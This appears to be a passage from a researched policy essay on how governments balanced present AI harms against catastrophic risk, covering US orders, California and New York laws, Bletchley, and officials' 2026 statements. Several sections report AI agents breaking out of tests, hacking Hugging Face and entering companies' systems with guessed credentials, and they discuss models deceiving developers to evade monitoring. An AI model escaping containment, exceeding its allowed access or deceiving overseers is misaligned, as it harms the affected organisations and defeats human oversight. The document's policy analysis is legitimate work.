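Owners also had to report computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. But these requirements only gave the government information, so a company could report alarming test results and still release the model.

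The sections on present harms covered much more of daily life. Biden told the health department to plan for the use of algorithms in public benefits, including a way to appeal to a human reviewer. Such an appeal might have helped someone like the elderly man in Harris's speech. The labour department had to write guidance on AI and discrimination in hiring by federal contractors. The attorney general had to report on AI in sentencing, policing and prisons.

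These sections put few new duties on companies. They mostly required agencies to study a problem, publish advice or coordinate the enforcement of existing law, and Biden merely "encouraged" independent regulators to act. Discrimination in hiring and lending was already illegal, but no federal law required a company to disclose that its model could help someone make a virus. The reporting duty filled that gap, which mostly did not exist for discrimination, so it does not necessarily show that Biden took catastrophe more seriously.

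### The rules for federal agencies

In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies, finished the rules that Harris had announced in draft. They appear in AGORA's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. OMB set minimum practices for two categories of AI. "Rights-impacting" AI has a legal or similarly significant effect on matters such as people's civil rights and equal opportunities. Software that decides benefit claims would be an example. "Safety-impacting" AI, such as software that controls a dam, could endanger things such as human life or critical infrastructure.

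Before using either kind, an agency had to take three main steps, according to Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government’s Use of AI*:

1. Write an impact assessment that covers the AI's purpose, expected benefit, risks and data.
2. Test whether it works in real conditions.
3. Decide not to use it if the risks still outweigh the benefits after attempts to reduce them.

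Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply, obtain a waiver or a one-year extension, or stop using the system, as the law firm Mintz (2024) explained.

Both categories, like the EU's high-risk tier, depend on what an agency uses the AI for. The second category covered some possible catastrophes, such as a dam failure that could kill thousands of people, but not a general model's ability to help design a pathogen, which Biden had left to the reporting duty. The rules also exempted the intelligence agencies. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, complained that harmful uses by national security agencies and state governments "remain largely unchecked".

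### What survived January 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* lists it as item (ggg) among the many orders he cancelled together. In a second order that week, published by the Federal Register (2025), he told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, to remove what he saw as barriers to innovation. He ended measures against both present harms and possible catastrophe, so the revocation did not put one ahead of the other.

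The companies' duty to report on dangerous models lapsed, but the rules for federal agencies continued in a different form. In April 2025, OMB replaced them with a memo, M-25-21, which merged the two categories into one, "high-impact AI", and kept impact assessments, testing before use, human oversight and a way to appeal. The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with more emphasis on national security dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

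Because one order covered both kinds of risk, revoking it could end both sets of measures. Two separate orders would probably have been no safer, since Trump revoked many others that day. An act of Congress would have been much harder to undo.

### The Bletchley Declaration

In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), twenty-eight countries, including China, and the EU called fairness, bias, privacy and data protection "critically important" issues to address. In the next paragraph they warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or a failure to control them. The declaration came close to covering the "full spectrum" of risks that Harris wanted addressed.

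The governments planned different responses to the two kinds of risk. They welcomed the work on bias and privacy already under way in other international forums. They promised in general terms to cooperate on the "broad range of risks", but set an agenda only for frontier AI. That agenda was to build shared scientific evidence and develop national policies, including safety tests and more openness from companies. They also promised to support a research network on frontier safety and to meet again in 2024.

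Even the agenda for frontier AI was weak. The governments set no budget or minimum standard and qualified several of their promises with "as appropriate", so a country could have ignored both biased software and engineered pathogens at home without clearly breaking its commitments.

A list like this still makes it harder for a signatory to dismiss either concern as illegitimate, and campaigners can quote it. But it does not help a minister who cannot do everything, since the minister could cite it to support whichever choice they made. Britain hosted the summit and signed the declaration, but 15 months later it dropped bias from its institute's work.

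On the summit's second day, a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and ten companies made a more specific statement, agreeing to work together on testing new models, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China was not among them. It is easier to check whether governments and named companies have tested a model than whether 28 countries have treated bias as important.

### A shared scientific report

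The most durable product of Bletchley is the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio and colleagues divide risks by how the harm comes about, and most of their categories include both present harms and possible catastrophes. The 2026 edition has three:

| Category | Subjects in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | Scams and other crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons |
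| Malfunctions | Unreliable systems, loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Effects on jobs, loss of human autonomy |

"Systemic" has a wider meaning here than in the EU's AI Act.

This arrangement avoids the argument about which risks count as "existential". An official who reads about AI-assisted fraud will find biological weapons in the same chapter, and can see that both risks depend on what a model will do for a criminal. Before Bengio and colleagues narrowed the report in 2026, the chapter on malfunctions covered both bias and loss of control.

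Officials who accept the same evidence may still disagree about what to do with it. The report contains no policy recommendations, which helps governments with very different views support it. A minister could accept all its findings and fund work on the subject of only one chapter.

### Two California laws

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the frontier AI law that followed his veto of SB 1047, on 29 September 2025. Two weeks later he signed SB 243, which covers companion chatbots, AI systems that people use for friendship or emotional support. The table draws on AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a legislative analysis of that bill by the California Legislature, and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025).

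| | SB 53 | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Catastrophic risk | Suicide and self-harm, sexual content for minors, and chatbots that pass for human |
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million | Anyone who offers a companion chatbot in California |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Have a protocol for users who talk of suicide, and remind known minors every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human |
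| Reports to the state | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yearly figures on referrals to crisis services, from July 2027 |
| Enforcement | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Injured people can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more |

SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. A large developer decides for itself what level of danger is too high and what safeguards to use, but must publish its approach and keep to it. SB 1047 would have gone further by making developers hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while policymakers are still unsure what to require.

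SB 243 has no threshold for computing power or revenue, since a small company's chatbot can harm a teenager as badly as a large company's. It exempts customer-service bots and some video-game characters. Victims can sue on their own behalf, which makes sense for a harm to identifiable people.

There is no sign that work on one bill slowed the other, but legislators removed outside audits from both. They dropped independent audits from SB 53, which would have started in 2030, to answer opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. They also raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Assembly members removed third-party audits from SB 243 and narrowed its other requirements before passing it 59 to 1, according to the California Legislature. Resistance to burdens on companies seems to have threatened each bill more than competition from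 the other did.

New York followed California in regulating frontier models. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. Hochul objected that the original bill imposed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Newsom had made a similar complaint about SB 1047, but he vetoed that bill, while Hochul negotiated changes.

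The amendments, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, brought the RAISE Act close to California's SB 53. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The law firm Davis Polk says New York will also set up an office in its financial regulator to administer the law. In California, developers report to the state's emergency office.

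### The audits return

California brought back audits for chatbots in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 1119. The law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after interacting with ChatGPT. It requires independent child-safety audits and, by default, limits children to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day (Xinhua, *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots*, 2026). A year earlier, SB 243 required only a reminder every three hours.

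Frontier models do not yet face an equivalent requirement. In November, California officials recommended mandatory safety standards and independent testing throughout a model's development and use, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They also want the state to have the power to order an emergency shutdown. The legislature has not enacted these proposals.

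Governor Newsom of California had already signed two laws that could help with both kinds of risk. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI for safety, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and honesty. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued the same month, listed frontier safety, children's safety and privacy together as areas where California had acted.

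### Tools that could serve both

An auditor who depends on the company under inspection may go easy on it, whether the test is for racial bias or knowledge of viruses, so rules on auditors' independence are useful for both. The tests themselves are harder to share. A bias audit might compare a program's decisions about different groups of job applicants, while a test for weapons knowledge needs biologists and secure premises. A state could have an excellent register of auditors with nobody on it qualified to run one of these tests.

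Incident reporting could also serve both aims, but California has split it between two laws. If a teenager dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot, SB 53 generally does not require a report, because the death does not result from loss of control and falls far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe. Under SB 243, companies will report only yearly totals of crisis referrals and descriptions of their protocols, not individual incidents.

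SB 53 can miss warnings of catastrophe too. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. State officials said this did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Where nobody is hurt and the damage is not enormous, a company has to report only if three things are true:

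1. The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring.
2. It did so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.
3. The episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

A single office with a wider definition could receive reports of both the suicide and the hack. But it would also receive many trivial reports, and its staff would need to recognise the few that mattered. Separate systems make this sorting easier but can miss incidents that fit none of their definitions.

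Legislators could also have made whistleblower protection general. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who worked on something else and discovered that a chatbot was encouraging self-harm would have to rely on California's ordinary whistleblower law. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualified. The narrower wording also excludes some people who might notice a catastrophic danger, such as a programmer on another team.

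Other tools, such as appeals against automated decisions and the screening of DNA orders, each address only one of the two risks. Biden's order planned for appeals over public benefits and also required federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders. A government that wants to deal with both risks has to pay for some of these single-purpose measures as well.

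### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

Scholars recommended dealing with both well before governments tried it. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh called the division into two camps a mistake. They argued that the two sets of problems are connected, partly because work to make existing systems more reliable may help with later systems, and because today's rules and institutions affect what governments can do in future.

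In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas more modestly proposed that the camps cooperate on particular policies even if they never agree about which risks matter most. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same decision for different reasons. For example, one town councillor may vote for a lower speed limit to protect children and another to reduce noise. Stix and Maas's examples for AI include protecting public debate from manipulation.

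SB 53 looks like an agreement of this kind. Its sponsors were the Secure AI Project, the youth-led group Encode, and Economic Security California Action, which is better known for campaigning on incomes and corporate power. Besides setting rules on catastrophic risk, the law started work on CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access to AI research. Someone who cared little about engineered pandemics could have supported the bill for the cluster, though this does not prove that the sponsors had different motives.

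California's November recommendations are a second example. They proposed shutdown powers and limits on AI that designs its own successors. Alondra Nelson, who had helped launch the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, was one of the four outside experts who advised on them. Her involvement suggests that people known for their work on civil rights can work on catastrophic risk without dropping their earlier concerns.

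Such agreements work better when people are choosing a policy than when somebody has to run it. People who support outside testing for different reasons can all vote for an agency that tests models. But when the agency can afford only one more specialist, its director must choose which risk that person will work on, and the reasons the supporters set aside matter again. If the law does not set priorities, the director will, probably with less public debate than the legislature would have had.

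The American AI Safety Institute, with its mixed brief, had this problem from the start. Biden's order added to the pressure on its parent, the Commerce Department, which within nine months had to produce guidelines for testing powerful models, report on ways to label and detect AI-made content, and start work with industry on screening DNA orders. These jobs drew on the same department's managers and, in some cases, the same technical agency, though the order does not show that any of them suffered because of the others.

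Dividing the work between agencies reduces this competition. Under Biden's order, Justice Department lawyers examined AI in sentencing while the Energy Department built tests for nuclear and biological dangers. But a danger can be missed if it fits neither agency's job, as could happen with the suicide case in California.

An agency that covers both subjects can also have a specific legal duty on each. Britain's institute had no such duties, because Sunak's government set it up inside a ministry without an act of Parliament, so Peter Kyle could take bias out of its remit with an announcement and a letter. If a statute had required the institute to test the most advanced models for bias, he would have had to ask Parliament to repeal that duty.

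## What has led officials to take catastrophic risk more seriously?

In the autumn of 2026, several officials who had put present harms first began to sound more alarmed about AI that escapes human control. Expert advice is the best-documented reason, at least in Britain. Warnings from AI companies and their staff prompted many of the first public responses. The incidents in which AI agents entered real companies' systems during tests probably also mattered, but they seem to have supported those warnings more than they changed minds directly.

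The order of events is important for judging what moved each official.

| 2026 | Events | Official responses |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break out of a test and hack Hugging Face | Andy Burnham becomes British prime minister and appoints Kanishka Narayan as AI minister |
| 8–11 September | A researcher quits Anthropic and says AI could kill everyone | Burnham acknowledges "risks to national security"; Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, says solutions exist |
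| 14–18 September | Heads of AI companies back a slowdown; Google discloses that its model entered three companies' systems | Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, calls for "pacing" the most capable models |
| 28 September–12 October | Debate about extinction continues | Narayan doubts the case for existential risk and complains of "doomerism" |
| 10 November | | Solomon calls AI that "goes rogue" a real concern |
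| Late November | A cyberattack hits Britain's work and pensions department; government experts warn Burnham | Burnham tells MPs that humans must keep control of AI |
| Early December | | Narayan says he is worried about human extinction |

### Narayan before and after

Narayan is a useful case study because he was a minister before and after the incidents of 2026. He became a junior technology minister in September 2025 and took his present job on 20 July 2026, according to his official biography, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*. Transformer's *Britain’s new AI minister actually ‘gets’ AI*, a profile written after his first appointment, described him as familiar with the arguments about AI safety but "certainly not a 'doomer'". In December 2025, well before the incidents, he told Parliament that unintended behaviour could lead to loss of control over advanced systems, according to Parallel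 Parliament.

He still did not think it was the most important one. At the Labour Party conference in late September, he said he was "much more focused on risks today", as Ahmed (2026) reported in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*. He named cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and models that "go beyond what humans have asked them to do". But he said turning this into an existential question required "logical loops" that were "quite significant and severe". PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reported that a few days later he complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster and asked for a middle ground between that and "boomerism".

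In his 12 October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) acknowledged the "extraordinary predictions" coming from AI companies and their employees, and said the government took such warnings extremely seriously. But in his next sentence he said, "The responsibility then begins with protecting people from new social harms." He then mentioned a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and a social media ban for children under 16.

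By early December, the AI minister was telling Times Radio that he was "incredibly worried" about the possibility of human extinction, according to *Ai Apocalypse* (Powell, 2026). Powell was retelling a newspaper column, so it is uncertain how strongly the minister put it. Lynch (2026) reported for the Press Association, in *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*, that he "suggested" he was worried.

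These statements conflict less than they seem to. Someone can think a disaster unlikely and still worry about it a great deal, and Narayan does not seem to have given a probability on either occasion. His job also limited what he could say. Burnham had just warned MPs about losing control of AI, and a minister who repeated the remark about "logical loops" that week would have seemed to contradict him. But Burnham does not mention extinction in any of the reported remarks, so loyalty did not require Narayan to talk about it, and Narayan's own view had probably changed somewhat.

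The timing suggests that the incidents were not the main cause. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all disclosed incidents before Narayan complained of doomerism. Two things changed between October and December: the government's own experts warned Burnham, and attackers disrupted a government department.

### The letter to Burnham

On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". He was referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) attributes his view to conversations with the AI Security Institute and the leaders of AI companies "over recent days".

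At Burnham's request, the institute published the letter in which it had briefed him. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, are the institute's director and its director of research. They made roughly this argument, as Self (2026) quotes them in *Burnham*:

1. AI companies are already using AI to build their next models, and there is evidence that this speeds up development.
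2. AI capabilities could therefore advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.
3. There is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be good enough for much more capable systems.
4. Clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way".

They said they were "highly uncertain" about the second point. The first is about the present, while the second and third are about systems that do not exist yet. The fourth matters most to the dispute over priorities, because it is a reply to officials who want proof before they act. Governor Newsom asked in 2024 for a study of how AI was developing before California regulated the largest models. If de Zoete and Burnikell are right, a government that waits for conclusive evidence may get it too late to use.

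It is less clear how much the letter changed Burnham's mind. The letter is dated 29 November, the day after he spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, so nobody can separate the experts' influence from the companies'. A prime minister who has already decided to act may also publish expert advice to justify the decision. Burnham had already acknowledged the risks to national security in September, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, and later that month he told the UN General Assembly that AI laboratories were a "multiplier of risk". His new concern in November seems to have been self-improving AI. He read the institute's main conclusion aloud to the committee, which suggests that he at least took his argument from the letter.

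Expert advice had also influenced British ministers before the incidents. In the February 2025 letter that explained why the institute would drop bias from its work, Kyle cited the *International AI Safety Report* when he wrote that risks might come from AI models themselves. Yet this advice did not lead Narayan to call for urgent action in 2025. By November 2026 the advice was more urgent. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Rapid progress in AI may therefore be the underlying cause, with experts explaining it to ministers.

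Part of the shift in British policy may have come from a change of government rather than from developments in AI laboratories. According to House of Commons evidence, a committee chair told Narayan that summer that the *Financial Times* had reported that the new prime minister's team was "acutely concerned" about "unfettered tech boosterism". Burnham also gave his AI minister a seat at the cabinet table.

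### Von der Leyen and Benifei

Von der Leyen took the risk of extinction from AI seriously much earlier than most leaders. In her September 2023 State of the Union address, she read out the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, published that May. She also proposed an international panel of experts on AI, like the one that assesses climate science, and presented the AI Act as a model for the world.

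In her September 2026 address, von der Leyen called for pacing the development of frontier models because of their disruptive potential. She also promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, Britain and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Soares reports that she planned to bring the leading AI laboratories together to discuss how to pace development. Her view of the danger may have changed little in three years, but her remedy had changed from a panel of experts to study the technology to pacing that would slow it down.

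She seems to have taken the word from the industry. Amodei had just argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed the idea. Politicians can call for slower development more easily after the companies have asked for it.

Her own officials were less interested in new measures. When reporters asked about Amodei's proposal, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The Commission also said that existing law requires developers to deal with possible loss of control, so it did not consider catastrophe too speculative for policy. Whether its present powers are sufficient is disputed, and the answer depends largely on how the AI Act applies to models still in testing.

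In 2023, Brando Benifei worried that debate about extinction would distract from surveillance and discrimination, but he now wants faster action on dangerous models. He told Soares that the AI Office already has the legal powers it needs, and that the Commission must give it the backing and expertise "to act immediately". He wants clearer rules and heavy fines "to disincentivize corporate irresponsibility", but would not ban research.

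That change of emphasis is consistent with Benifei's 2023 argument that lawmakers should work on actual problems, because by September 2026 companies had disclosed break-ins by their models. In the remarks Soares quotes, Benifei talks about holding companies responsible and does not mention extinction.

### Solomon's order of priorities

Evan Solomon's position changed less. When reporters asked him on 9 September about the Anthropic researcher's resignation, he said that such warnings were not new and that regulatory and technical solutions existed, according to CP24's *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears* (2026). His main example was privacy legislation and a new regulator to enforce it. A privacy regulator may greatly help people whose data a company has misused, but it has little to do with a model that could kill everyone. He also mentioned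 government investment in AI safety and the work of Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI pioneer who leads the *International AI Safety Report*.

Two months later, at a press conference in Vancouver, he said of the "alignment problem" that people expect a system to do one thing, and "it goes rogue and does something else". He called this "a real concern" (Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'*). He then said that the "number one priority" at home was the safety of Canadians and their children, privacy and data. He listed bills that would let people have deepfakes taken down, delete their data and stop companies from using surveillance to set prices.

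Solomon had more to offer on loss of control than in September. He said the government had put another $50 million into the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which works on model testing and incident reporting. Canada and Germany had invested $150 million in Bengio's attempt to build an AI that cannot go rogue. He and the prime minister, Mark Carney, had also proposed an international body for AI, like the one that monitors the world's financial system.

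A minister who names children's safety first can thus still spend substantial sums to address loss of control. Solomon's stated priorities and his budget differ somewhat, although the comparison is imperfect because a law against deepfakes can cost a government little while costing companies a lot.

### Trump's exception

Donald Trump faced the same incidents and warnings, most of them from American companies, but reacted differently. In September he called talk of AI risks a hoax. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He said he worried that slowing American laboratories would let China catch up.

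According to Ahmed, the White House reportedly warned G20 members to take a "hands off" approach to new global rules. When Burnham called for guardrails at the end of November, ABC News contrasted his warning with Trump's priority of winning the AI race against China.

Trump's case shows that incidents and warnings are not enough to change a government's policy when its leader has other priorities. In these remarks, he put the race with China ahead of guardrails in general, rather than putting discrimination or deepfakes ahead of catastrophe.

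Access to experts may explain some of the difference between Trump and Burnham. The American government's testing centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News. But governments also fund the advice they want to hear, so the small budget could be a result of Trump's priorities as much as a cause of them.

### Weighing the four causes

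**Warnings from companies and their staff** drew the fastest responses from officials. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years.

Burnham and Solomon had to answer questions about this the next day. Darren Jones, a former minister, cited Hubinger's comments in a letter asking Burnham for an international treaty on AI, according to Gaydio. By 11 September an Irish minister, Peter Burke, had promised that his government would assess the risks, as Burne (2026) reported in *Minister says AI risks will be assessed*. Later that month, Narayan said governments must take such fears seriously when laboratory staff voice them, according to Ahmed.

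Most of these first responses contained no commitments. Solomon pointed to work already under way, and Burke promised an assessment. The warnings made it hard for ministers to avoid the subject but did not determine how they responded.

**Expert briefings** are the best-supported explanation, because Burnham read from one in public and repeated its reasoning. They also influenced some politicians before the summer. In May 2026 Andrew Leigh, an Australian assistant minister, used a lecture on the economics of extinction to argue for stronger guardrails. Michael West Media's *Fears rogue AI could lead to ultimate demise of humans* (2026) reports that he cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of such a catastrophe in the next century. The estimate covers more than AI, and Leigh thought rogue AI and engineered pandemics were the most likely ways for humanity to end.

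Sir Desmond Swayne, a British MP, wrote that he was only one chapter into a book on AI and extinction when he asked a leading expert at a parliamentary committee how scared he should be. Swayne is a backbencher, not a minister, but his case shows that a politician can become concerned through argument alone.

The effect of the incidents is harder to assess. In one, Google's model entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, using credentials that it had guessed and apparently treated as permitted. Such cases gave officials concrete examples to cite, and Soares writes that they fuelled the industry's call to slow down, so they may have influenced von der Leyen through Amodei's essay. But Coxon was complaining mainly about a race to build superintelligence, and Hubinger wrote that "the risk from present models is low". Both were warning about systems much more capable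 than those involved in the incidents.

**Public pressure** probably led officials to talk about AI more without settling which risk they should put first. Coxon's post had 175 million views by late September, though one person can account for several views. Burnham said it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had become a prominent issue since July. But much of the worry that ministers acknowledged was about things other than catastrophe. According to Eastern Eye, Narayan was discussing AI's effect on work when he told an interviewer that summer that "people are right to be worried". In Canada, Solomon was also dealing with a backlash against data centres. An official who followed public opinion might therefore have focused on jobs and electricity bills that autumn.

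### Has loss of control become a present harm?

The new statements might not reflect a change of principle at all. Perhaps officials still put present harms first, and the incidents moved loss of control from the list of speculative dangers to the list of present ones. If so, three things should be true:

1. Officials should still give familiar present harms priority.
2. They should mention incidents when they explain why loss of control worries them.
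3. Their concern should extend only about as far as the incidents did, to hacking and disobedient agents, and not to extinction.

Officials have mostly put present harms first. Narayan said that the government's responsibility "begins" with social harms, and Solomon named children, privacy and data as his top priority. Burnham is a partial exception, since he promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

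The second hypothesis has mixed support. Narayan included models that exceed their instructions among his concerns about "risks today", which is almost exactly what the hypothesis predicts. Benifei's demand for immediate action also followed the break-ins. But Burnham cited a different kind of incident. He told MPs that AI tools had enabled the attack on the work and pensions department, and that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, although he gave no totals. These are cases of people misusing AI, so they show that AI-assisted hacking is a present harm, but not that AI systems are escaping control.

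The third prediction fails for Burnham and for Narayan in December. Burnham's central argument was a forecast about self-improving AI, which no incident had demonstrated. Narayan worried about extinction, which is far worse than anything the agents had done. Von der Leyen, Kyle and Leigh had all raised catastrophic or existential dangers before the incidents.

The companies whose systems the agents entered suffered a present harm under the usual definition, because they are identifiable institutions. But people were able to stop the agents, so on the scale that Charlotte Stix and colleagues proposed, these cases were at most "bounded" loss of control, and some may have been only "deviations". "Strict" loss of control, which is severe and very hard to end, remained a forecast. An official could accept that mild loss of control was already happening and still think extinction far-fetched, as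 Narayan did in September.

The hypothesis therefore explains Benifei's position and Narayan's earlier one fairly well, but explains Burnham's badly. A weaker version, that officials respond to present evidence of a future harm, fits Burnham better. Companies were already using AI to build their next models, and his experts told him where this could lead. Officials reason the same way when they strengthen a dam because engineers have found a crack.

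The British government's plans are split in the same way. At home, Burnham promised to pass a cybersecurity bill that would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours, and the Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, defending against AI-powered attacks and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Much of this addresses attacks that are already happening. To keep future AI under human control, he proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 will sign in November 2027. He admitted to MPs that the world could not wait that long to act. That week, Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, said that no government had fully grasped what was coming in the next few years, though he acknowledged minor progress, according to Hindustan Times' *'Extinction in few years'* (2026).
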